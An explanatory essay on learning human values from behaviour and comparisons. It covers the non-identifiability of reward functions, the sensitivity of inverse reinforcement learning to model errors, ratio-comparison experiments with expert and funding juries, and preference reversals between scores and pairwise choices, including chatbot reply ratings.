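A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Every pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce the driving, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the driving. The programs for the pairs in the last two rows of the table are barely longer than that minimum, because a few extra lines of code turn a program for her driving into a planner that ignores all rewards, or into a reward of 1 for each move she makes.

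Putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner turns the first row into the second. This takes almost no code, so the sensible driver and the version of her with both signs reversed are about equally simple to describe. If we choose the wrong one, an AI system that tries to help her will do the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a case where this is less far-fetched. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but in both cases she reasons well from her estimate of his hand.

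### How strong is the argument?

Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation of the driver takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They make only the modest assumption that a reasonable language can express a few basic operations briefly, such as putting a minus sign in front of something or picking the largest number from a list. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that this doesn't favour the true explanation either.

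Their claim that the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones has less support. They call it a conjecture and argue for it by pointing out how messy human biases are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planning would have to include the size of every such effect. This is plausible, though someone might one day find a short theory of human error. Even then, simplicity could not select the right pair, because its mirror image would still be about as simple.

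People work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, to do this, people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. For example, we reject the idea that the driver longs to avoid hospitals but always fails, because we already believe that people are moderately good at getting what they want. The argument therefore allows values to be inferred from behaviour, provided that some of the information comes from elsewhere.

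### What can be added to the record

One source is knowledge of the mistakes people tend to make. Suppose the doctor has nine days to write a report. The effort of writing it is worth −1 to her, the finished report is worth 3 to her some weeks later, and finishing earlier is very slightly better. Like many people, she counts anything after today at half its value. Writing today is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to her, and writing tomorrow looks worth −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so she puts it off each day until the ninth. She can't delay any further then, and she writes it because 0.5 is better than nothing.

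An algorithm that assumes she plans consistently will badly underestimate how much she values finishing the report. A consistent planner would write it on the first day or never, so after one day's delay the algorithm infers that finishing is worth less than 1 to her. Allowing for random mistakes helps little, because she makes the same choice eight days in a row. An algorithm that allows for her kind of discounting can recover the correct value of 3. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues on inferring such biases together with preferences.

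The approach works to the extent that the list of biases is correct. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it, and ran into serious practical difficulties.

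Watching people in several environments helps resolve a different ambiguity. Following the doctor to the clinic where her treatment works for only half the patients shows us whether she values the cure or the prescription. Armstrong and Mindermann note that for someone who plans perfectly, a wide enough range of environments removes all the ambiguity except the choice of zero and unit. But watching more environments can't rule out the mirror image, who makes the same choice as the original at every clinic.

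Values can also be inferred from comparisons. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) adapts algorithms for both comparisons and demonstrations. The aim is to learn what each value means in a given setting and how heavily each agent weighs it. The paper tests the algorithms in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. In the route-choice simulation, correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn. Simulated agents follow the response model their designers give them, so success in these tests is little evidence that the algorithms can handle human error.

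Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to comparisons. The doctor who picks reply A could in principle prefer B and always answer backwards. To rule this out, we need only assume that she understood the question and answered it honestly. To infer the same preference from her behaviour, we would have to assume that she knew her options, foresaw their results and planned well. So when people can judge the outcomes, we have a good reason to prefer comparisons. A commenter on *Data for IRL*, an online research summary about learning values from behaviour, also expects comparisons to work better than inverse reinforcement learning.

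### How far a small error can mislead

No response model will describe people exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. Skalse and Abate answer this question for the three standard models. The table shows which mistakes about the person each model can contain and still give nearly correct values, assuming we are right about her discount factor and how her surroundings work.

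| Response model used | Mistakes that leave the full ranking of policies correct |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The Boltzmann-rational model does better if we want only the best policy. It finds that policy whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever pattern her mistakes follow. This is reassuring for work that experts usually get right, but it doesn't help with the doctor's report, where on eight days out of nine she acts differently from a consistent planner with her values.

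All three models are fragile to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. However small the error, Skalse and Abate can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the true and inferred reward functions, and at that distance the two are almost unrelated. They find the result for the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily and can seldom tell which value a person used. All three models also assume a constant discount rate per step, whereas behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply.

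Skalse and Abate also prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can lead to inferring the opposite reward function. The proof uses people who hardly care about anything. For example, if reaching the hospital is worth 0.01 to the driver instead of 10, and β is 1, she takes the market road 50.04% of the time, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point reverses the conclusion. Such people are probably rare, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, so the result matters less in practice. They suggest setting a minimum size for rewards.

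These theorems describe what can happen with unlimited data and the least favourable reward function, not how often it happens. The experiments by Chan and colleagues suggest that improving the response model is worth the effort, but given the theorems, nobody can guarantee in advance that a particular improvement is enough.

### Wrong beliefs and missing information

Even a person who plans perfectly can plan from false information. Suppose the ambulance driver hears on the radio that the road from the market to the hospital is closed, when it is open. She takes the longer route by the school. An algorithm that assumes she knows the road is open can account for the detour by giving the market any penalty above 1.71, the difference between the two routes. An AI system trained on that reward function will avoid the market even when the delay could harm a patient.

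*Data for IRL* illustrates the same mistake with a walker who takes a longer path because he doesn't know about a shortcut. The algorithm may infer that something on the longer path attracts him. Skalse and Abate cite a related finding by Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) that a mistake about which options a person was choosing between can sometimes have catastrophic effects on the inferred rewards.

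The record can also leave out something the person knew. In an experiment for *Data for IRL*, an agent had to fetch a key from one corner of a grid before it could open a chest in another. The data did not show whether the agent had the key. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning placed rewards along the path and failed to recover the connection between the key and the chest. The version based on causal entropy did much better here, though it doesn't solve the general problem.

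Medical records have many gaps of this kind. Suppose two patients have nearly identical notes, but the doctor sends one to hospital because he looked grey and was short of breath on the stairs. If nobody wrote that down, the algorithm must treat the decision as noise or attribute it to something in the notes, such as the patient's age or postcode. This problem gets worse the more an expert relies on what she sees and hears.

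Values are also harder to infer when people follow long plans. A trainee surgeon practises stitches every evening for two months to pass one exam. The theory that she just enjoys stitching correctly predicts her actions on 60 of 61 days. A theory that identifies her goal but slightly misjudges how often tired people skip an evening may predict fewer. An algorithm rewarded only for predicting actions can therefore select the wrong theory of what she wants. If the record stops before the exam, the enjoyment theory fits every day in it.

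### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

Researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence by showing people short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. The usual response model assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to choose the clip with the larger total. But a viewer may instead judge how good the decisions of the person in the clip were.

The two readings make different predictions in the driver's town. In one clip she drives from the station to the market, and in another from the station to the school. Neither clip reaches the hospital, so both collect a reward of 0, and the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. But the first decision loses nothing, while the second takes her from a position worth 9 to one worth 7.29. This loss of 1.71 is the clip's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best available decisions. If viewers compare regrets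 with Bradley–Terry noise, they choose the first clip 85% of the time.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid, then asked them to choose between pairs of short clips. Because the experimenters had set the rewards, they could calculate the total reward and the regret for every clip. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did. Reward functions learned under the regret model also led to better behaviour in the game.

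They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, and that comparisons based on totals do not in several situations. The town illustrates one weakness of totals. Adding 2 to the reward for every move raises the total of any two-move clip by 4, so choices between such clips stay the same. But with the added reward, a driver does better by circling for ever, which is worth 20, than by going straight to the hospital, which is worth 12.8.

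Decisions in a delivery game are relatively easy to judge, because viewers know the rules and can see the whole map. Someone comparing two clips of surgery may have little idea what the best next step was. If people do judge decisions, their answers also depend on the setting in which they judge. Viewers at the doctor's first clinic will favour her usual treatment over the alternative, 9 to 7, because it works nine times in ten there. A developer who treats those choices as a measure of the reward for prescribing it will apply the same preference at the second clinic, where the treatment is worth 5 to a doctor who values cures.

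## What happens when experts say how many times better one thing is?

The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference in value from how often a person's choice between two options changes. In a ratio comparison, the person states the size directly. If the doctor says reply A is twice as valuable as reply B, and B is three times as valuable as C, her two answers put all three replies on a ratio scale.

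Those answers imply a third, because if A is x times as valuable as B, and B is y times as valuable as C, then A must be xy times as valuable as C. Here, xy is 6. If she says 4 instead, her answers still rank the items consistently, but no set of values fits all three. Ratio comparisons can therefore expose inconsistencies that a search for cycles would miss. Fifteen items make 105 pairs, but 14 answers that link all the items are enough to determine their relative values, so each further answer can be used to check the others.

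Passing the test is weak evidence that the values are right, because a judge who remembers her earlier answers can pass by multiplying them, without thinking about the replies.

### Saaty's consistency ratio

The mathematician Thomas Saaty built a decision-making method on answers like these in the 1970s. In his analytic hierarchy process, a judge first splits a decision into criteria, such as safety and kindness for the doctor's replies. She compares the options two at a time on each criterion, then compares the criteria themselves, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme preference). Her answers fill a square table, with the ratio of A to B in one cell and its inverse in the cell for B to A. The values come from the table's principal eigenvector, the list of positive values that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table.

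If the answers for n items pass the multiplication test exactly, multiplying by the table enlarges that list by a factor λ equal to n. Any inconsistency makes λ larger. Saaty's index of inconsistency is

(λ − n) / (n − 1)

and the consistency ratio divides it by the average index for tables of random answers. Zero means perfect consistency, and 1 is as bad as random. Saaty advised judges to rethink their answers if the ratio rose above about 0.1.

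For three items, λ = 1 + k + 1/k, where k³ is the indirect answer divided by the direct one. The doctor's 6 and 4 give a consistency ratio of about 0.02, so she passes easily. She would fail only if one number were nearly three times the other. But a perfectly coherent judge can also fail, because the scale stops at 9. If such a judge thinks A is worth 5 times B and B is worth 5 times C, she should answer 25 for A against C. Answering 9 instead puts her just over the limit. Saaty advised grouping items of similar size and comparing within groups.

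The main objection to the method is rank reversal, which Belton and Gear raised in 1983. Adding an option can change the order of the existing options. Suppose A is 4 times as good as B on safety, B is 5 times as good as A on kindness, and the two criteria count equally. The method turns each set of ratios into shares of 100% and averages them, which ranks B first. Adding an exact copy of B then puts A first.

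| Reply | Safety | Kindness | Average | Safety, with the copy | Kindness, with the copy | Average, with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 17% | 48% | 67% | 9% | 38% |
| B | 20% | 83% | 52% | 17% | 45% | 31% |
| Copy of B | – | – | – | 17% | 45% | 31% |

B wins at first, and A wins once the copy is added. The consistency ratio is zero both times, so it doesn't detect the reversal. Saaty replied that copies can legitimately matter, since some things lose their appeal when they become common. That may apply to hats, but a second copy of a reply gives the doctor no new evidence about which reply would help the patient. A later version of the method measures each option against the best one on each criterion, which keeps B ahead here. Multiplying the ratios instead of averaging the shares also keeps B ahead, because A is then worth 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 of B on the two criteria together,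 whatever else is on the list.

### Six researchers value 15 works

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (March 2022), Sempere tried ratio comparisons on much less similar items. His six participants were researchers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He hoped to base a unit of research value on their answers. He expected the group to eventually influence several million dollars of grants.

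Each participant spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, which ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory. Participants saw two works at a time in an app and estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The app then expressed every value as a multiple of the value of one reference work, the paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

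The six rankings were much alike, with exceptions such as a post that its writer, Linch Zhang, valued far more than the other participants did. He was at the low end on another of his posts, so bias towards his own work is not the obvious explanation. The similarity is evidence that the participants shared a rough order, but it can't show that each person's judgements were transitive, because the app ruled out cycles. The app chose its questions by merge sort, which sorts small groups and then merges them, and never asks about a pair whose order already follows from earlier answers. Someone who had put A above B and B above C was therefore never asked to compare A with C.

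The experts' values covered very different ranges. Fin Moorhouse's covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, which makes his top item about 126,000 times as valuable as his bottom one. Gavin Leech's covered 12.6, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

A range of trillions isn't absurd in itself. One commenter under Sempere's post defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on AI, and a short wiki entry. The commenter estimated that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying these gives 10¹¹, but all three numbers are guesses, and being wrong by a factor of 10 on each could change the answer a thousandfold.

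Individual participants also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin judged one work, K, to be twice as valuable as J, L to be 100 times as valuable as K, and M to be twice as valuable as L, which makes M 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as J. When he compared M with J directly, he said 33 times. Leech tried especially hard to be consistent, yet the distance between two of his items was 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another.

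### Repairing the contradiction

Getting a single number for M against J requires reconciling 400 with 33. Sempere followed every route through a participant's answers that led steadily up or down from an item to the reference, and took the geometric mean of the results. For Yagudin's four answers, this gives √(400 × 33), or about 115.

Another method is least squares on logarithms. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so the multiplication test becomes an addition test, and one can find the values that minimise the sum of squared errors. Here the two routes differ by a factor of 12.1. The method spreads this discrepancy equally over all four answers, changing each by a factor of 1.87, the fourth root of 12.1. The three steps shrink to 1.07, 54 and 1.07, and the direct answer grows to 62.

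| Way of combining the four answers | Value of M, with J as 1 |
|---|---|
| Use only the direct answer | 33 |
| Least squares on logarithms | 62 |
| Geometric mean of the two routes | 115 |
| Use only the three steps | 400 |
| Smallest total error on logarithms, without squaring | Anything from 33 to 400 |

Least squares gives the direct answer more weight than the long route because any of the three answers along that route could be wrong. That makes sense if every answer is equally uncertain. It is less convincing if Yagudin was sure about "twice" and unsure about "100 times", since the repair has turned both of his "twice" answers into a difference of 7%. Attributing the whole error to the "100 times" answer would make L worth about 8 times K and M worth 33 times J. We can't tell from the answers which repair is right, so the result depends partly on the choice of method.

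In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Moss (2022) applied least squares to the logarithms of all six participants' answers. The method also measures inconsistency, as the typical size of the leftover errors. For five of the participants, a typical answer was off by a factor of between 2.4 and 2.8. Yagudin was among the most consistent, despite the 33 and the 400. Leech's factor was 9.2, but removing four outlying answers brought it down to 2.4. His values also covered the widest range, and his errors as a fraction of that range were about the same as Moorhouse's.

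Moss thinks it is a mistake for experts to try to be consistent, because a person who adjusts each answer to fit the last one no longer gives independent evidence. He also sees no statistical reason to rule out cycles, and would be happy to ask the same question twice with some time in between.

Moss was impressed by how well the six agreed, while Sempere had been disappointed by the same data. On the coefficient of agreement Moss used, where 1 is perfect, the group scored 0.70, and pairs of people ranged from 0.40 to 0.91. But such a coefficient measures people's disagreements relative to the spread of the items, and these items were spread very widely. If the works were evenly spaced over the average range of 7.6 orders of magnitude, a score of 0.70 would leave two people typically differing by a factor of 50 or more about the same work. That is good agreement for separating great papers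 from forum comments, but nearly useless to a funder choosing between two decent papers.

### The same person, two methods

Sempere's next test used the kind of items that funders compare. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (September 2022), six participants, four of them from the first study, valued nine grants that a large charitable funder had made to research groups, fellowships, a seminar series and other recipients. This time participants gave ranges, such as "1 to 10 times as valuable", that were meant to contain the right answer with 90% probability.

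Five of them made two sets of estimates, first with the app and then by filling in a tree. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant of its type, and each reference grant with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Both methods were meant to estimate the same quantity, so a person with a settled view should have produced similar ranges with both.

In 19 of the 45 cases (42%), the person's two ranges did not overlap. One participant had a single mismatch among the nine grants, and another had six. When two ranges don't overlap, at least one of them must miss the right answer, so if a person's 90% ranges contained the right answer nine times out of ten, at most a fifth of the pairs could fail to overlap.

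Some of the mismatch may come from the procedure. Sempere didn't remember making clear whether he wanted a grant's actual or expected value, and many ranges were suspiciously narrow. He had also planned to combine estimates with the geometric mean, which fails when some estimates are negative, as they can be for a grant that may have done harm. Still, he had chosen these people for their judgement and knowledge of the field, and their answers often fell outside their own stated ranges when the form of the question changed.

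### When ratios decide who gets paid

Deep Funding, a project to support the open-source software behind the Ethereum blockchain, has collected ratio comparisons from more people. Jurors see two software projects, choose the more valuable one and say how many times as valuable it is. In a later funding round, $350,000 was approved for allocation this way, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*.

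*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) covers 611 answers from 51 jurors. When exactly two jurors had judged the same pair, they chose the same winner for 63% of 60 pairs of core Ethereum projects and 89% of 28 pairs from a more varied set of general software components. These samples are small, and jurors choosing at random would agree half the time. So for projects of similar importance, the experts were often unsure even which ranked higher.

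Niemerg, in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, gives a slightly different count for the first phase, about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors. He found that jurors disagreed about which of two projects was worth more 40% of the time. The median answer was that one project was worth 5 times the other, but the median ratio was only 1.8 in the set of values that best fitted all the answers. He concluded that jurors exaggerate differences by a factor of about three.

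That conclusion may be unfair to the jurors. Suppose every juror says the project she prefers is 5 times better, and two jurors disagree about which is better 40% of the time. On each pair, about 72% of jurors would favour one project and 28% the other. Their opposing answers partly cancel on the logarithmic scale, leaving a combined ratio of about 2. Disagreement alone could therefore produce most of the gap between 5 and 1.8, without any juror overstating what she thinks.

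A single answer can greatly affect the result. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organisers reconciled this with the other answers, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding. The form could not show the juror this consequence, so nobody knows whether they intended it.

The formula for combining answers matters here too. Gasquez, who took part in the project's prediction contests, reports in the notes *Deep Funding* that it has a very large effect on what projects receive. To limit the influence of extreme answers, the pilot used Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. One project still got 30% of the weight, which jurors did not find reasonable. One remedy Gasquez suggests is to ask only which project is better, not by how much. That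 would remove the 999s, but the organisers can't divide money without knowing the sizes of the differences, so they would need another source for them.

### Why the ratios disagree

Averaging would reduce any random error behind the contradictions. With a typical error of a factor of 2.4 per answer, averaging six independent answers would cut the error to a factor of about 1.4. But some differences between the participants would remain however many answers each of them gave. When Moss pooled all six participants, his 95% interval for the value of Shannon's paper still ran from 44 to 10,740 times the reference. He doubted that the width was exactly right, but even a much narrower interval would leave the value very uncertain.

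An unclear question could account for part of this. Some participants in the first study didn't know what Sempere meant by "value". It could mean everything that followed from a work, the difference the work made compared with a world without it, or a fair share of the credit among everyone who contributed. These readings give very different values for Shannon's paper, because someone else might have invented information theory a few years later. Different readings explain why people disagree with each other, but they explain why a person contradicts themselves only if that person changes reading from one pair to the next, perhaps thinking of readership for two forum posts and of historical influence for two famous books.

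Lack of time is another possible cause of the inconsistency, and Sempere thought participants would have been more consistent with more of it. Leech made fewer than 40 comparisons, and an hour or two for that many leaves a few minutes for each. The Deep Funding jurors took about as long, with medians of 2.8 minutes for the core projects and 1.3 for the others. *deepfunding jury analysis* found little sign that longer thinking helped these jurors. On the core projects, the slower of two jurors seldom gave a very different answer. On the varied components, the slower juror typically gave a smaller ratio but rarely picked a different winner. This is weak evidence, since nobody knew the right answers, the times included typing, and harder pairs probably take longer. The times also differed only by minutes, and a week of research into one paper's influence might change a juror's answer a great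 deal.

That leaves the possibility that the participants had no ratio to report. Sempere suspected that people in his field have "relatively undeveloped assessments" of what projects are worth, and one participant admitted to having very little intuition for how much difference a piece of research had made without thinking about it deeply. If so, the participants partly constructed their numbers as they answered, though their rankings were too alike to have been entirely invented. Most plausibly, they had a rough order and sense of scale, and the app required more precision than their judgements contained.

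### Breaking the question into parts

After the second experiment, Sempere still thought ratio comparisons were useful for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he preferred to spell out how a grant was supposed to work and estimate each step. His example was the grant for Oxford research on the politics of AI. He guessed a 12% chance that someone would build human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that the builder would be the company DeepMind. He also estimated that the research group would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

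He calculated from this that the group reduced the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe by 0.081 percentage points. The correct result is 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.162 percentage points. He seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges and reconsidered the last step, he got 0.52 percentage points. So this approach does not produce stable values either, but unlike a bare "33 times as valuable", it shows the steps, so a reader can find the mistake and dispute the 5%.

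Later work by the same group still used ratios, but as a way to store values. *Relative value functions* (2023) are based on the idea that some comparisons are much easier than others. An evaluator may know quite precisely how one conference compares with another, and one forum post with another, but have only a vague idea of how many posts are worth as much as a conference. Converting everything to a common unit makes all the comparisons vague. The proposal is to store a function that returns the ratio between any two items and the uncertainty in that ratio, so the easy comparisons stay precise.

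In the discussion of that proposal, one reader expected people to give contradictory tables, such as one in which an apple and a banana are each worth five cherries but an apple is also worth two bananas. Someone replied that a computer program can easily make the tables consistent. That is true, but the consistency then comes from the program, just as the absence of cycles in the first experiment came from merge sort.

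### Does discussion help?

About a month after the first estimates, Sempere held an hour-long discussion in which participants went through the grants one by one and talked about their disagreements. They then made new estimates by dividing roughly 100 points among the nine grants. The new estimates largely agreed, and all six ranges for the Oxford grant overlapped.

The estimates agree less than they seem to. The six ranges for that grant overlap only between 48 and 54, and one of them ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anything. The results also can't be compared cleanly with the earlier round, because participants gave averages before the discussion and medians after it, and the points were a new format that some found easier than comparing pairs. One person had only read the notes of the discussion. Sempere counts the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, which seems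 fair.

Whether this agreement is a sign of accuracy depends on why people changed their estimates. A commenter on the first experiment had predicted that discussion would produce more consensus, because big disagreements probably come from facts that only some people know, such as how many buyers of a bestselling book ever read it. If one participant knows what became of a grant and tells the others, they have good reason to change their estimates. The commenter also noted that people differ in persuasiveness and status, and a group can agree by following whoever sounds most confident. Sempere points out that even this may help if the group defers to the person who knows most about each grant. Another commenter cited research suggesting that people who share assessments give more weight to each other's criticism than to each other's praise, which would make a group more cautious about funding.

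Some designs would make the causes easier to separate. Sempere had earlier suggested a procedure like the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Participants would first make their own numbers consistent, then compare them and give reasons. Keeping the first estimates, as one commenter proposed, would also show how fragile each person's view had been. Niemerg's new form for Deep Funding jurors instead displays a ratio suggested by an AI model next to each question. Jurors liked the help, but if their answers now agree more, the suggested ratio could be the reason.

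Sempere proposed checking the grant values by having a separate group estimate them independently. If that group held its own discussion and arrived at similar values, shared knowledge would be the more likely explanation for the agreement. If each group agreed internally but on different values, the participants would have been persuading one another.

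## Do scores and comparisons give the same answer?

When Sempere replaced his app with a tree, the same researchers often gave the same grants different values, although they estimated ratios both times. Moving from scores to comparisons is a bigger change. Developers usually assume that the ranking stays the same, so if the doctor gives reply A a 6 and reply B a 4, she should pick A when she sees them together.

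Decision theorists use the term procedure invariance for the assumption that equivalent ways of measuring something give the same order. It holds for weight, since the same object turns out heavier whether we compare two objects on a balance or weigh them one at a time. The classical theory of preference makes the same assumption about people, as Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) explain in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. According to the theory, each person has a definite order of preference, and every proper method of asking should reveal it.

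### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets with similar average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. The table covers six pairs.

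| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students who chose the safe bet usually priced the long shot higher later. The opposite reversal was rare. Careless answers can't explain this, because no rate of random mistakes around a single true preference would produce these four numbers. The students weren't indifferent either, since those who chose the safe bet reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

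Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One participant said his assessment of a bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Buying prices produced fewer reversals than selling prices. But reversals persisted when 14 men played for real money after answering every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven reversed at least once, and the experimenter then tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more after he showed them how a trader could keep taking their points by selling them the long shot, swapping it for the safe bet and buying that back for less. The last two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings.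 Casino customers made the same reversals in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the pair's follow-up study in Las Vegas.

However, prices differ from scores. In earlier work by the same pair, ratings of how attractive a bet was depended mostly on the chance of winning, as choices did, while prices depended mostly on the size of the prize. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that ratings and buying prices ranked bets differently. These experiments show that the form of a question can reverse a ranking, but they give less reason to expect a reversal between scores and choices than between prices and choices.

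### Why choices favour the most important quality

Tversky and colleagues studied a different pair of methods, choice and matching. In matching, a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. For example, she might say what chance of winning $750 would be as good as a 1 in 10 chance of winning $2,500. If she later has to choose between the two options, she should have no reason to favour either.

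People tend to choose the option that is better on the most important attribute, a pattern psychologists call the prominence effect. Suppose the doctor cares most about safety, and says how much kinder a less safe reply would have to be to be as good as a safer one. If we then show her the safer reply and one that is exactly that much kinder, the effect predicts that she will still pick the safer one. She can easily justify that choice by saying "it was safer", whereas weighing safety against kindness takes some thought.

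In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (2020), Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues found the effect in judgements about medical projects. Participants stated, for instance, how many male patients one project must save to be as attractive as another that saves 100 female patients. Between 88% and 95% treated men and women as equally valuable. When they later had to choose between the matched projects, over 80% chose the one that saved women.

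The choices may have exposed a preference that people were unwilling to put into numbers, or people may have valued the patients equally and used gender only to break the tie. A Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish these explanations. In either case, it would turn an 80–20 split into a gap of 1.39, enough to multiply a chatbot's odds by four when the penalty strength τ is 1.

Scores appear to fall between choosing and matching in how strongly they favour the option that is better on the most important attribute. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people favoured that option most often when choosing, less often when rating on a scale, and least often when matching.

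### Judged alone or side by side

A judge giving a score also usually sees only one item, whereas a judge making a comparison sees both. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated this difference by asking for a price in dollars in both cases. He asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among those who saw only one, the average offer was higher for the smaller dictionary.

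Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. An attribute that is hard to judge in isolation therefore counts for less when people see one item at a time. He tested this prediction with two applicants for a programming job, one with better grades and the other with more experience of an obscure computer language. The 112 students said that grades were easier to judge than experience. As predicted, they offered the applicant with better grades a higher salary when they saw the applicants separately, but leaned towards the more experienced one when they saw them together.

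Neither format gives an obviously right answer for the dictionaries, but other cases are clearer. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged dinnerware sets separately rated a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw the two sets side by side, they favoured the larger one. The larger set contains everything in the smaller one, so the separate judgements look mistaken. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review many other reversals between joint and separate judgements.

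The doctor could make the same mistake. Reply B's warm tone is easy to notice, but she may miss that it doesn't mention a stiff neck until she sees reply A beside it. Patients normally read one reply at a time, so scores given to single replies may predict their satisfaction better, but that doesn't make those scores the better guide to which reply would help them.

### Scores and comparisons of chatbot replies

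Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested the assumption on replies from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored replies one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared them in pairs, with "equal" as an allowed answer. Each reply or pair went to four workers, and the analysis combined the answers of three. This is how the two formats lined up on 500 pairs:

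| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats preferred the same reply | 27.3% |
| Both gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Only the scores gave a tie | 27.5% |
| Only the comparison gave a tie | 17.5% |
| The formats preferred opposite replies | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that scores and comparisons disagreed on 58% of pairs for humans, but their own table of human answers gives 59.4%. The 58% matches their table for the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Either way, in about three quarters of the human disagreements, only one format gave a tie. These needn't be contradictions, because a worker can give two replies a 6 and still like one better. About 80% of the scores were 5, 6 or 7, so most replies had to share three numbers.

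The 14.2% are true reversals, so no single order can fit both the scores and the comparisons. That share looks small only because ties were so common. When neither format gave a tie, the winners differed about a third of the time.

It's less clear that the format caused the reversals, because different people did the scoring and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one worker's comparison matched the verdict of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", and got 62.7%. The same rule gives 63.1% for the table above, so scores agreed with comparisons about as well as people agreed with each other when they all made comparisons. Combining three people's answers should remove some noise, so the format may still have had some effect. But ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the headline figure. A cleaner experiment would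 have the same people use both formats, with some questions repeated within each format as a baseline.

In another test, annotators scored the two replies in each pair together. On 58% of pairs, these scores ranked the replies differently from scores given to each reply separately. This suggests that switching from scores to choices isn't the only reason scores and comparisons disagree.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers value different qualities when scoring replies than when comparing them, but their evidence conflicts. Their summary says that workers reward density when scoring and accuracy when comparing. In one of their examples, however, the workers who compared replies liked the dense one, and those who scored it marked it down for being dense.

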